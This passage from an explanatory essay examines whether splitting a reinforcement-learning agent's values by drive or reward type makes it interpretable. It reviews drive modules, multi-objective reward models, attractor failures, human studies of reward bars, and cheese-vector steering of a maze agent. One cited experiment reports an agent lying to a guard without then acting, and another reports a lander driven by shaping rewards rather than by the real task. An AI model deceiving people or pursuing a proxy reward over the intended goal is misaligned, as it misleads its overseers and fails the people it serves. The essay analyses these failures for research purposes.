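The deficit is how much the agent lacks something it needs, the stimulus is how relevant its situation is to that need, and the gain sets how much the drive matters to this agent. Suppose the gain is 1 and the baseline 0.1 for both hunger and thirst. A hungry agent (deficit 0.8) with some food nearby (stimulus 0.5) has a hunger strength of 0.5. If it is less thirsty (deficit 0.4) but close to a pond (stimulus 0.9), its thirst strength is 0.46.

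Each possible goal then gets its strength from the drives it would serve, weighted by how relevant they are to it. The agent picks a goal at random, with better odds for stronger goals. A typical rule makes each goal's chance proportional to $e^{\text{strength}/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets the amount of randomness. If "find food" serves only hunger and "find water" only thirst, the agent would choose food about 60% of the time at $\tau = 0.1$.

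A goal such as "find food" can explain a long series of moves, including a detour that looks pointless when each move is viewed alone, so an observer does not have to add up four values at every step. But Clarion calculates drive strengths with neural networks, and its lower level selects actions with another network that has learned Q-values. The explicit goal explains the agent's general direction, while the way it chooses individual moves may be as opaque as in an end-to-end policy.

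Researchers can test whether a drive affects behaviour by changing its gain. In one Clarion simulation, agents with drives for food, reproduction and honour foraged on a grid and could contribute part of what they found to a common store. Halving the gain on the food drive generally shortened their lives. The drive therefore influenced their behaviour, but lifespan is too crude a measure to identify which decisions changed.

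Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems modelled on the brain, proposes that an agent combines its drives when it evaluates a plan. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which acquires its knowledge during life, and a steering subsystem, which is mostly fixed by the genes. The learning subsystem produces a thought, such as "I'm going to eat candy now". Hundreds or thousands of small predictors then estimate what would follow, for example a sweet taste or tears. The steering subsystem combines these predictions with direct signals such as pain and hunger to give the thought an overall rating. The brain discards thoughts with poor ratings and keeps those with good ones, which can then control behaviour.

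In this scheme, a present need can override past experience. An animal may have learned to expect something unpleasant from a very salty source. If it is short of salt, the steering subsystem can respond to the prediction "about to taste salt" by rating the approach as good, despite the bad learned rating. Someone could follow this reversal from the predictions and the animal's salt level, but not from the overall rating alone.

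Yann LeCun proposed a related design for autonomous machines in 2022. A fixed intrinsic cost module measures the machine's discomfort as a weighted sum of terms, which could include hunger or pain. Another module can change the weights to suit the situation. A separate critic learns to predict future discomfort, and the machine uses a model of the world to search for actions with low expected cost. Because the designer writes the intrinsic cost by hand, its terms measure what their labels describe as long as the machine perceives its situation correctly. The critic's predictions are not guaranteed to be accurate even then, because they are learned.

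LeCun and Byrnes both describe designs, but neither provides a trained agent in which to test the parts. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* says that in designs of this type, a programmer can at least point to where the world model and the value function sit in the computer's memory, even though both may be large and no one may be able to interpret them. An investigator would then know where to look for the agent's values, but would still have to read them.

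### Separate scores for language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning after the models have learned to predict text. A reward model, usually a second network, rates the answers and can rate several qualities separately. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Haoxiang Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model that scores answers on attributes such as honesty, verbosity and safety, with a small additional network that weights the scores to suit the prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to judge answers against a checklist written for each prompt.

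Such scores make the reward easier to inspect. If answers grow longer during training, a developer can check whether the verbosity score is responsible. It would be natural to expect the trained model to contain matching parts, one for honesty and another for safety, but the training gives it no reason to. In its simplest form, the change that training makes to the model's weights after one answer is

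$$\Delta\theta \propto \left(\sum_k w_k r_k\right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights in the model, $r_k$ for the separate scores and $w_k$ for their importance. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\nabla_\theta$ marks the direction in which to adjust the weights to make that answer more likely. The scores affect the model only through their weighted sum. If honesty and brevity count equally, an answer that scores 0.9 for honesty and 0.3 for brevity changes the model in the same way as it would with the scores reversed.

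A widely used training method loses still more information about the separate rewards. It generates a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. Suppose there are two answers and two criteria, each worth a point. If one answer earns 0 points, the adjusted rewards are −1 and 1 whether the other earns 1 point or 2, so the model learns equally from meeting one criterion and from meeting both. GDPO, a method that researchers at Nvidia published in 2026, preserves this difference by adjusting the rewards for each criterion separately before adding them. Training still uses a single number for each answer to update all the model's weights together.

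The simulated animal's drive modules affect every move it makes, whereas a reward model's scores usually affect a language model only during training. The animal consults its four lists of Q-values before each move, so changing the water module's output can change the next move. If someone edited a reward model's honesty score after training, the language model would answer as before until it was retrained. A developer can, however, keep using the reward model after training, for example to pick the best of sixteen generated answers. Its scores then explain why that answer was chosen, but not how the language model wrote the sixteen.

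## How drives combine, and what a list of drives leaves out

Anyone can check how the four-module animal adds its modules' Q-values, which seems to satisfy the premise that the parts combine simply enough to account for the action. But each Q-value predicts what the animal will collect, and that depends on what it does later. If these predictions rest on a wrong assumption about its later moves, the animal can make an absurd decision even when it adds the values correctly.

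### Predictions that assume sole control

Under ordinary Q-learning, module $i$ shifts its estimate for the latest action towards

$$r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s', a')$$

Here $r_i$ is the module's own reward, $s'$ the new state and $a'$ a possible next action. The maximum picks the next action that is best for drive $i$. This would be right if module $i$ alone controlled the agent from then on, but the agent takes the action with the highest total. The water module therefore credits a move with water that the animal will reach only if it heads straight there, even when it is about to go to the food because it is hungry.

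Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that modules trained this way make the agent as a whole behave suboptimally. They propose training each module with Sarsa, a learning rule that replaces the maximum with the module's value for the action the agent actually takes next. Each module's values then predict how much of one reward the agent will collect given how it behaves, and the agent can reach the best overall policy.

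For example, suppose three goals lie one step from the agent in different directions. Each gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent reaches it, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent can also stay put. If it moves to one goal, the other two are then two steps away.

| How the modules learn | Action | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each assumes sole control | Move to A | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 2.62 |
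| Each assumes sole control | Stay put | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.70 |
| Each follows the agent's real policy | Move to A | 1 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 2.47 |
| Each follows the agent's real policy | Stay put | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 2.22 |

In the first pair of rows, the agent chooses to stay put. Nothing has changed at the next step, so it makes the same choice again and never moves, while each module keeps predicting that the agent will reach that module's goal on the following move. In the second pair, the values account for the agent being able to visit only one goal at a time, so it sets off toward one.

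Someone who read only the first two rows would conclude that the agent was about to collect all three rewards. They could catch the error by running the agent and comparing each module's prediction with the discounted reward that follows. Here each module predicts 0.9 but receives no reward.

The same error can make an agent act pointlessly instead of freezing. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, gave an agent one module for utilitarianism and another for a rule-based ethics. The agent could save people from a runaway trolley by pushing a large man, but first it had to lie to the guard protecting him. The utilitarian module gave the lie a high value because its estimate assumed that the push would follow. At the next step the other module often outvoted it, so the agent lied but saved no one, which neither theory favours. When the modules learned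 from the agent's actual choices, the agent never lied without pushing.

Sarsa's values can be misleading as explanations because they include the results of random moves the agent makes during training. A robot that learned to walk beside a cliff might show a large penalty for falling, although the finished robot never steps off. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues avoid this in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* by using the value of the next action with the highest total, whichever action the agent took in training. They proved that both the total and its components become correct if the agent stores a separate value for every state and action. They also tested learned approximations in a small grid world, comparing the components with exact values. The error almost vanished for their method and for Sarsa, but remained large when each module learned as if it alone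 controlled the agent.

### When an agent gets stuck

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, call a state like the one between the three goals an attractor. In their definition, a state $x$ is an attractor if

$$\max_a \sum_j w_j Q_j(x,a) < \gamma \sum_j w_j \max_a Q_j(x,a)$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of module $j$, whose values assume sole control. The left side is the best total that any single action can achieve. The right side is the total for wasting one step and then letting every module have its own way, which is impossible when they want different things. The agent may keep moving and still be stuck, if it wanders among several such states without reaching a goal. Random tie-breaking won't free it, because the useless action has a strictly higher total.

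Whether the agent stays put depends heavily on the discount factor $\gamma$. With $k$ goals one step away in different directions, moving to one scores $1 + (k-1)\gamma^2$ and staying scores $k\gamma$, so the agent stays if $\gamma$ is above $1/(k-1)$. This threshold is a half for three goals and a third for four. Laroche and colleagues proved more generally that attractors cannot occur if actions have predictable results, the agent can undo every action, no reward is negative, and $\gamma$ is at most $1/(|A|-1)$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. Attractors also cannot occur if no action is ever worse for any module than waiting a turn. Some scheduling problems meet this condition, since work on one job need not set back another. Navigation doesn't, because a step towards one goal is often a step away from the rest.

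Neither guarantee applies to the four-module animal, because its discount factor of 0.5 is above the limit of one third for an agent with four moves, and its rewards can be negative. Dulberg and colleagues found that it kept its levels steady anyway. However, its modules learn by ordinary Q-learning, so each one still estimates values as if it alone controlled the animal.

Laroche and colleagues saw the problem in a maze game in which an agent collects fruit and avoids two ghosts. Each of the 75 possible fruit spots had its own module. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent went straight to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came close. With $\gamma = 0.4$, it played almost perfectly, but a discount that low makes distant fruit nearly worthless, and once the researchers added noise to the rewards, the modules could no longer detect it. Modules that estimated values under the agent's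 joint policy did better at $\gamma = 0.9$, even when the noise had a hundred times the variance.

They proved that this joint method finds the best overall policy if every module receives the full state. If a module receives only part of it, its values depend on a guess about what the agent will do, and the guarantee no longer holds. This is a problem for anyone who wants readable modules, because restricting a module's inputs is the surest way to keep its label accurate. A water module with no information about food cannot predict when hunger will divert the animal, but if it has that information, its output can change whenever the food level does. The output then measures how much the animal will actually benefit from water, rather than how useful a move would be to an animal that cared only about water. Either could reasonably be called the value of water, so a reader needs to know which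 one the table shows. Changing only the animal's food level and checking whether the water column changes would help to show which it is.

### Arbiters that learn

Adding is only one way to combine modules. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes taking the lowest of the modules' values instead when an agent must avoid several moving objects. A reader would then need to look only at the most threatening object.

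*Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) cites an earlier proof that no rule for combining modules can meet five reasonable conditions at once when the agent has three or more actions to choose from. One condition is that multiplying a module's values by a constant should not change the agent's choice. Adding the modules' values together violates this condition, so a drive can dominate just because its designer used larger numbers. Simpkins and Isbell demonstrated this with a simulated rabbit that had one module for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, a rabbit that added the values scored worse.

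Their alternative is an arbiter that learns by trial and error which module to use. Its own reward is 1 for food, 0.5 for a safe step without food and 0 for meeting the wolf. The rabbit takes the action that the chosen module ranks highest. This rabbit did equally well with either reward scale.

The arbiter does not use how highly a module rates its top action. If the food module rates "left" at 0.9 and the wolf module rates "right" at 0.2, the rabbit may still go right because the wolf is near. The list of module outputs doesn't explain this choice because it leaves out the arbiter's own values. Scaling up one module's values would show that their size has no effect. Changing the wolf's position in the arbiter's input while keeping the module outputs fixed would show how the arbiter responds to that position.

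Dulberg and colleagues suggest a learned arbiter that reweights the drives from moment to moment. In the earlier table of invented values, halving the weight on water would cut the score for "up" from 0.6 to 0.35 and raise the score for "left" to 0.4. The animal would then go left, although no module's output had changed. Displaying the weights would let readers check the arithmetic again, but it would not explain why the arbiter produced them.

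Staples (2026), in *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning*, built an agent that seeks food while avoiding obstacles and a predator. Four controllers, named "stabilize", "avoid", "approach" and "explore", each propose a movement and a priority. The arbiter converts the priorities $p_j$ into weights and blends the proposals:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{p_j}}{\sum_k e^{p_k}}$$

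By the end of training, the entropy of these weights, a measure of how evenly they were spread, was 0.046. Four equal weights would give 1.39, while 0.046 corresponds roughly to one controller having over 99% of the weight. The agent also earned a better average score than two single-network agents.

A 99% weight on the "avoid" controller may not fully explain a move. Every controller also receives a command signal from a central network that draws on all the agent's senses and its memory, and all four learn from the same total reward. The "avoid" controller could therefore learn to steer towards food in response to some command signals. Low entropy in the weights is also limited evidence, because it would occur if one controller ran the agent all the time, and Staples cautions that decisive weights do not guarantee good switching. One could test the switching by recording which controller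 has the largest weight when the predator is near and when it is far away. To test the central network's influence, one could copy the command signal from a chase into a calm moment and leave the controllers' other inputs unchanged. If the "avoid" controller's proposal changed sharply, much of the decision would have come from the central network.

### Separate outputs, shared layers

Modules with separate outputs can still share most of their computation. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents to drive on a simulated highway, with rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-most lane. The network has 25 inputs and two shared hidden layers of 256 neurons. Each reward has its own single-layer head with five outputs, one per action. By these figures, the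 shared layers contain about 95% of the parameters.

Septon and colleagues say that values split this way faithfully represent the agent's decision model. That is true of the last step, where the agent adds the values to choose an action. But the display shows three separate bars for values that come mostly from one shared network. If a shared neuron wrongly signals that the next lane is clear, the bars for changing lanes and speeding up may both be wrong, and a reader could mistake their agreement for two independent reasons. Retraining the network to give speed less priority might also alter the other two heads.

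One could measure how separate the heads are by switching off shared neurons one at a time and recording how much each head's values change in identical states. If most neurons affected all three heads about equally, the heads' labels would describe only their outputs. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) instead uses a separate network for each reward, so damaging one does not change the others' outputs for the same camera image.

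### Needs that interact

A list with one number per drive also assumes that the drives' contributions can be added together. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) explicitly requires the total reward to be a linear function of its components. Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic reward generally isn't linear, because it depends on how far all the levels together are from their set points.

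In the earlier example with food and water both at 3, the single network earned 1.53 for raising food to 4, and it would earn the same for water. Raising both earns 4.24, which is 1.18 more than the two separate rewards combined. The animal earns 1.53 for whichever it does first, eating or drinking, and 2.71 for the second. Crediting each need with 2.12, half of the total, would be a bookkeeping convention that doesn't correspond to anything the animal computes.

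The pneumonia model handled interactions by including terms for pairs of features. An animal with four needs could require up to 15 terms, one for each need and each combination of needs, and most people would find such a list hard to use. The four-module animal requires no combination terms because each need counts separately. But if hunger and thirst together were more dangerous than the sum of each alone, its modules would not include the extra danger.

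To detect an interaction between needs, researchers can change the food level alone, then the water level alone, then both, and measure the difference in value between the same two moves each time. If the effect of changing both differs from the sum of the separate effects, the needs interact. This test is worth running even on an agent that adds its modules' values, because a food module that receives the water level may respond to it.

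### A wrong sum can still be inspected

Defenders of decomposed values can reply that these faults are at least visible. Juozapaitis and colleagues had an agent whose modules each estimated future reward as if that module alone would choose every later action. The agent stood directly below a treasure worth 15 and pushed right against a wall until the episode ended. A single total would have shown only that the agent valued pushing right more than moving up. The separate values showed that it predicted additional gold for every action except moving up. Moving up took the treasure and ended the episode, while any other move appeared to leave time to fetch the gold and return. At a discount factor of 0.99, a one-step delay reduced the treasure's value by only 0.15, so even a small predicted gain from gold was enough to keep the agent there.

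In a simulated moon landing, they also found large positive values for rewards that could only be penalties. They traced the error to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. Early in training, it had pushed some values slightly above zero, and later updates amplified the mistake. A positive total would not have looked wrong, since the task also offers positive rewards.

The reply is strong for debugging, but the separate modules caused the agent's trouble at the wall in the first place. A single learner has no gold module making its own plans, and the corrected method of Juozapaitis and colleagues keeps the list without the false assumption. Reading a flawed list correctly also takes some knowledge of how the agent learned it. The gold value kept the agent at the wall, so it explained the decision accurately, but an observer who read it as a forecast would have wrongly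 expected the agent to fetch the gold.

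## What people learn from values split by drive

The fourth premise holds that a person who sees an agent's parts can predict or correct it. The researchers who caught an agent pushing against a wall had built that agent and knew how it learned, but the premise also covers people without that knowledge, such as a warehouse worker who works beside the delivery robot and has never heard of a Q-value. Several research groups have tested something close to this by showing people decomposed values as reward bars, a chart with one bar for each type of reward.

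### Why this move and not that one

The values for a single action don't explain a choice. In the earlier table of invented values, the animal went up, and its largest value for that move was water, at 0.5. But water favoured going right even more, at 0.6, so water cannot be the reason it went up instead of right. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore subtract one action's list of values from another's, which gives a reward-difference explanation:

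$$\Delta_c(s, a_1, a_2) = Q_c(s, a_1) - Q_c(s, a_2)$$

Here $c$ is one drive or reward type, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two actions. For up against right, the differences are +0.4 for food, −0.1 for water, 0 for salt and −0.2 for warmth, so the animal preferred up because of food. For up against left, they are −0.1 for food, +0.7 for water, −0.3 for salt and 0 for warmth, so it preferred up because of water. The correct explanation of the move therefore depends on which alternative the person has in mind.

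An agent with many drives would produce a long list of differences. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to a minimal sufficient explanation, the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Suppose one action beats another by 6 for food and 2 for warmth but loses by 3 for water and 1 for threat. The disadvantages total 4, and food alone exceeds that, so the explanation is "food". It omits warmth because the agent would have chosen the action without that advantage.

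Sometimes one advantage is not enough to outweigh the disadvantages. If the differences are food +5, warmth +3, water −6 and threat −1, the disadvantages total 7, so both food and warmth are needed. To show why food alone was not sufficient, the explanation also includes a matching set of disadvantages, the fewest that make every listed advantage necessary. Removing warmth, the smaller advantage, leaves 5, which water alone outweighs, so the explanation includes water and leaves out threat.

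Juozapaitis and colleagues tried these explanations on their simulated moon lander. Near the landing pad, the agent fired its main engine mostly because of the rewards tied to its speed and its distance from the pad. Both are shaping rewards, which a designer adds to guide learning. The reward for landing safely had almost no influence there or at most other points they examined. A developer would want to know this, because an agent driven only by shaping rewards may fail at the real task when the two conflict. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* likewise presents value decomposition as a tool for people still designing an agent. However, the lander result comes from experts inspecting their own work, with no comparison group.

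### A strategy game and 124 non-experts

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it made 14 decisions, each time attacking one of the four quadrants of a map. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its friends were damaged. It had a separate neural network for each of six reward types, such as "enemy fort destroyed" and "friendly fort damaged", and added up the networks' values to choose a target. These networks are drive modules in the strict sense, although each received the whole map.

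One group saw only the map, the agent's actions and the score. A second group also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect an output. The researchers made these by altering an object, for example turning a friend into an enemy, and measuring how much each value changed. A third group saw reward bars instead, and a fourth saw both. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

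People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, wrote significantly better descriptions than people who did not (p = 0.012). If the bars had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance in about one in 80 studies. The evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086). When Anderson and colleagues compared each group with the control group, only the group that saw both bars and maps did significantly better (p = 0.005). Each group had only about 30 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from bars alone.

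Some of the benefit may also have come from how the researchers introduced the bars. The researchers gave people credit for saying that the agent tries to maximise its score, and 36 of the 46 people who said so had seen bars. But the tutorial had described the bars to them as "the AI's prediction for the score it will receive in the future", which comes close to stating the answer.

Participants also predicted each of the agent's choices, and the bars helped much less with this task. People made each prediction before seeing the explanation for that decision, because otherwise they could have picked the target with the largest total. The task therefore tested whether earlier explanations helped people predict choices on a new map. No group showed signs of improving over the 14 decisions.

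At three of the decisions, the participants who had seen both bars and saliency maps did worst and the control group did best. In one of these, a control participant guessed correctly that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant who had seen both explanations tried to account for the agent's own health, which objects were friends, and a supposed preference for healthier enemies. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

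The bars could mislead people who saw them without the saliency maps. At the tenth decision, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, and every participant who had seen only bars got it wrong. The agent's own health mattered there, which was easier to learn from the saliency maps. Bars seem to have helped a little at the fourth decision, when the agent attacked one enemy instead of saving a friend from another. Most people got this wrong, but about two-thirds of those who got it right had seen bars, compared with roughly half of all participants.

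It makes sense that people could describe the agent better without predicting it better. They can learn from the bars that the agent adds up expected gains and losses without knowing how large each gain or loss will be on a map they haven't seen.

### The "paranoid" agent

The bars also showed that the agent often predicted heavy losses from damage to its friends, even when it was attacking an enemy. After training, though, it never seemed to attack a friend unless it had no other option. Anderson and colleagues describe the agent as paranoid. Only eight participants noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars.

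The cause was the agent's training. It learned by Sarsa, whose values include the results of random exploratory moves, and even at the end of training 10% of its moves were random. Suppose (with invented numbers) that one quadrant always contains a friend and that hitting it costs 100 points. The agent then hits the friend by accident in one decision out of 40, at an average cost of 2.5 points per decision. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Anderson and colleagues used, and a game that never ends, the expected future cost is

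$$2.5 \times (0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \dots) = 2.5 \times 9 = 22.5$$

The bar for friendly damage would therefore show about −22.5 for an attack on an enemy, even if the agent never chose to hit a friend. The accidents stop when training ends, but the agent keeps the values it learned from them.

Like the gold value that kept another agent at the wall, these bars were faithful only in a limited sense. The agent did add them to its totals, but they poorly predicted what it would do to its friends after training.

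The leftover penalty for friendly damage may also have affected the agent's choices. If it lowered every action's total by 22.5, it would cancel out in a reward-difference explanation and would not change which action the agent chose. But the penalty is smaller for an attack that brings the agent closer to death, because less time is left for accidents. The participant with the best description suggested something similar, that the agent attacked the largest base to take the most damage and so spare its allies later. One could test this by setting the values for friendly damage to zero in the finished agent and checking whether it picks different targets.

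The bars did not show where the agent's fear came from. One participant who noticed the fear thought the agent was afraid of a future map with four friendly forts, where it would have to attack one of them. That explanation fits the numbers on the screen, but the researchers explained the fear differently because they knew how Sarsa works. Non-experts with the bars could therefore spot a fault that people without them missed, but they would have struggled to repair it.

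### Ranking an agent's priorities

Septon and colleagues asked people which rewards an agent prioritized, a question that reward bars are better suited to answer. They trained four highway-driving agents and three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different priorities. One driving agent, "Fast and Furious", earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right-most lane. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent prioritized or whether it was indifferent. Some watched short videos of the agent, and others saw still images with reward bars. The researchers chose the scenes either at random or by looking for moments when the agent's choice mattered most.

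After screening, 127 people remained in the highway study and 159 in the Ms. Pac-Man study. In both games, the groups with bars did significantly better than the groups with videos (p between 0.014 and 0.018 for the highway, and below 0.001 for Ms. Pac-Man). For "Fast and Furious", the two groups with bars got 55% and 44% of the comparisons right, and the two with videos got 26% and 18%. Guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33%.

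This is the clearest evidence that people learn something about an agent from reward bars. However, participants could almost read the answer off the chart, and Septon and colleagues suggest that the bars may have suited the task too well. The Ms. Pac-Man result is also weaker because the researchers determined each player's preferences by watching its actions and Q-values over several games, so the correct answers came partly from the same numbers that the bars displayed. Participants could have scored well even if those numbers poorly reflected the agent's behaviour. The highway result is more informative because the correct answers came from the reward settings, but its statistical support was weaker.

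Bars did not help with every agent. One Ms. Pac-Man agent valued blue ghosts only slightly more than ordinary pills. Among people who saw its most important moments, 31% identified this preference from bars and 30% from videos.

The charts were also incomplete. Every driver lost 3 points for a crash, but the charts had no bar for the crash penalty, so someone could mistake a lane change that avoided a collision for a preference for changing lanes. In Ms. Pac-Man, participants saw bars only for the action the agent chose, so they could not work out why it preferred that action to another. The bars could also be too tall, because in both games each value was calculated as if its drive alone controlled the agent.

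### Adding what would have happened

Videos and bars may also work better together. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) used the highway game again, with a new kind of video. The video shows what the agent did, and a red rectangle moving away from the agent's car shows where the car would have gone if the agent had taken its second-best action first. Both paths continue for seven steps.

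In the first study, each participant saw only one kind of explanation, and the researchers analysed answers from 115 of the 147 people they recruited. In the second, 50 people tried three kinds, and the researchers analysed answers from 49 of them. The table gives the average share of correct answers about the agents' preferences.

| What people saw | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary videos | 31% | Not tested |
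| Videos of both outcomes | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Reward bars and videos of both outcomes | 64% | 63% |

The combination beat bars alone in both studies (p < 0.001). In the second, people always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped them, but the first study didn't have this problem and produced nearly the same result. The combination likely helps because the bars show what the agent expects to gain, while the video shows what actually follows.

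The scores for bars alone are less impressive. Amitai and colleagues call them better than random, but how much better depends on the answers people could choose from. Their example question is which of two behaviours the agent cares about more. Guessing would have given 50% if those were the only two answers, or 33% if people could also answer that the agent was indifferent, as in the earlier highway study.

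Participants were poor judges of what helped them. In the second study, 57% ranked the videos of both outcomes first, even though these produced the lowest scores. 53% ranked the combination last, and one person called it too confusing. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that researchers should measure what users can do with an explanation as well as what they think of it.

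### Can people read agents without modules?

All the agents in these studies had split values, so the results do not show how people would have done with an end-to-end policy. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) provide some of that evidence in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four single-network Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating power pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from one of four kinds of explanation.

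The most successful explanation was a video of the agent acting in a similar situation during its training. With it, people chose the right goal 53% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They were right 22.5% of the time with a saliency map and 28.7% of the time with a sentence describing the agent's next action. People who felt very confident after reading that sentence were right only 21% of the time.

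The remaining explanation split the agent's value by time instead of by type, showing how much reward the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps. People got 34.9% right with it, mostly because they could recognise the agent whose goal was to lose a life, which was the only one that expected negative rewards. They did little better than chance on the other three goals. Splitting a value into parts is therefore not enough to make an agent's goal clear, and the parts have to match the question people want to answer.

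The 53% can't be compared directly with the scores for reward bars, because choosing one goal out of four is a different task from ranking pairs of rewards. But it shows that people can often identify an end-to-end policy's goal by watching it, without the help of labelled parts.

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to comparing separate and joint designs. Its agents had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker interfered with their actions. Two of the agents used a separate safety policy that could take over when the risk was high, and a third had learned the task and safety together. The 270 participants, 30 for each combination of agent and explanation, saw estimates of future reward and risk, a graph summarising the agent's behaviour, or both. They answered questions about what an agent would do, why, and whether it would succeed.

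| Explanation | Separate safety policy (AdvExRL) | Separate safety policy (RRL-MF) | Joint training (SQRL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and risk values | 74% | 69% | 63% |
| Graph of behaviour | 80% | 40% | 73% |
| Both | 81% | 79% | 72% |

The agents with separate safety policies do better in five of the six possible comparisons, which Shefin and colleagues take as support for keeping safety separate. The support is weak because the three agents were trained with different methods and did not perform equally well. The AdvExRL agent was also the safest under attack, which may have made its success easier to predict. When people who had seen only the values were asked which of two agents was safer, only 40% picked the one with AdvExRL's safety policy over the one with no protection.

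How Shefin and colleagues obtained those values may matter more for the premise than the scores do. They trained the reward and risk estimates by observing a finished agent, without looking inside it. The same could be done for an end-to-end policy whenever someone can say which rewards to track, so people can see an agent's value split by drive even if it has no drive modules. Such bars can be good forecasts of what the agent will collect, but the agent doesn't use them, which is the opposite weakness to that of the paranoid agent's bars.

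A fair test would therefore train a modular agent and a single network on the same rewards until they performed equally well. One group of people would then see bars showing the modules' own values, and another would see bars fitted to the single network. If both groups predicted the agents' moves equally well, the benefit would come from the chart rather than the modules. The modular agent might still be easier to correct, because reducing the water module's values can change the animal's next move, while editing a fitted bar cannot. None of these studies asked participants to repair an agent.

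## Finding goals inside end-to-end networks

Researchers can change what an end-to-end agent does by editing its network's activations, but not by editing a chart fitted to the agent. If they can locate a goal in those activations and redirect the agent by changing them, they have found something close to a readable motive in a network without separate drive modules. That would weaken the case for drive modules.

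### Eleven channels and a piece of cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies one such network, which has 3.5 million parameters and moves through mazes to reach cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When tested with cheese in other places, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. Training had not favored one habit over the other, since both had led to the same place.

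They first studied this choice using only the agent's behavior, in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. A simple statistical model based on three distances predicted the choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps, so cheese that is close in a straight line attracts the agent more, even if walls make the route long.

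A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. The researchers inspected pictures of these grids and found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. To test this, they replaced the 11 channels' activations with those from another maze and checked whether the agent's most likely move changed at the point where the routes split. Across 200 mazes, the move changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

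If the channels held only the cheese's location, the second figure would be zero, so they also carry a little other information. The first figure is less disappointing than it looks, because a new cheese location often requires the same first move, and an agent already heading for the corner may ignore the cheese wherever it is.

Mini and colleagues could redirect the agent by setting one activation out of 32,768 to a large positive value. The agent then often went to the corresponding part of the maze, although squares far from its usual route to the top right were harder to target. To measure success, they averaged the probability of each move along the direct path to a square, then averaged the results over all squares. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Placing real cheese on the target square worked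 better than either edit, which suggests that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they had not found.

A researcher can switch off the animal's water module completely, but because of those missing mechanisms, disabling the eleven channels would leave an unknown amount of cheese-seeking in place. The researcher might not discover it until the agent met an unusual maze.

The edits also worked in only one direction. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top-right corner worked only when they added it. By contrast, a designer can increase or decrease the weight on a drive module.

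Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, so the vector and the eleven channels seem to represent where the cheese is, more than how much the agent values reaching it. Editing them is enough to send the agent somewhere else, but it doesn't explain how the network weighs the cheese against the corner. In the four-module animal, the columns of the table show the equivalent comparison.

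### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable, and good play requires looking ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays well without any built-in model of how the game works. The agent has three layers with memory and runs them three times before each move.

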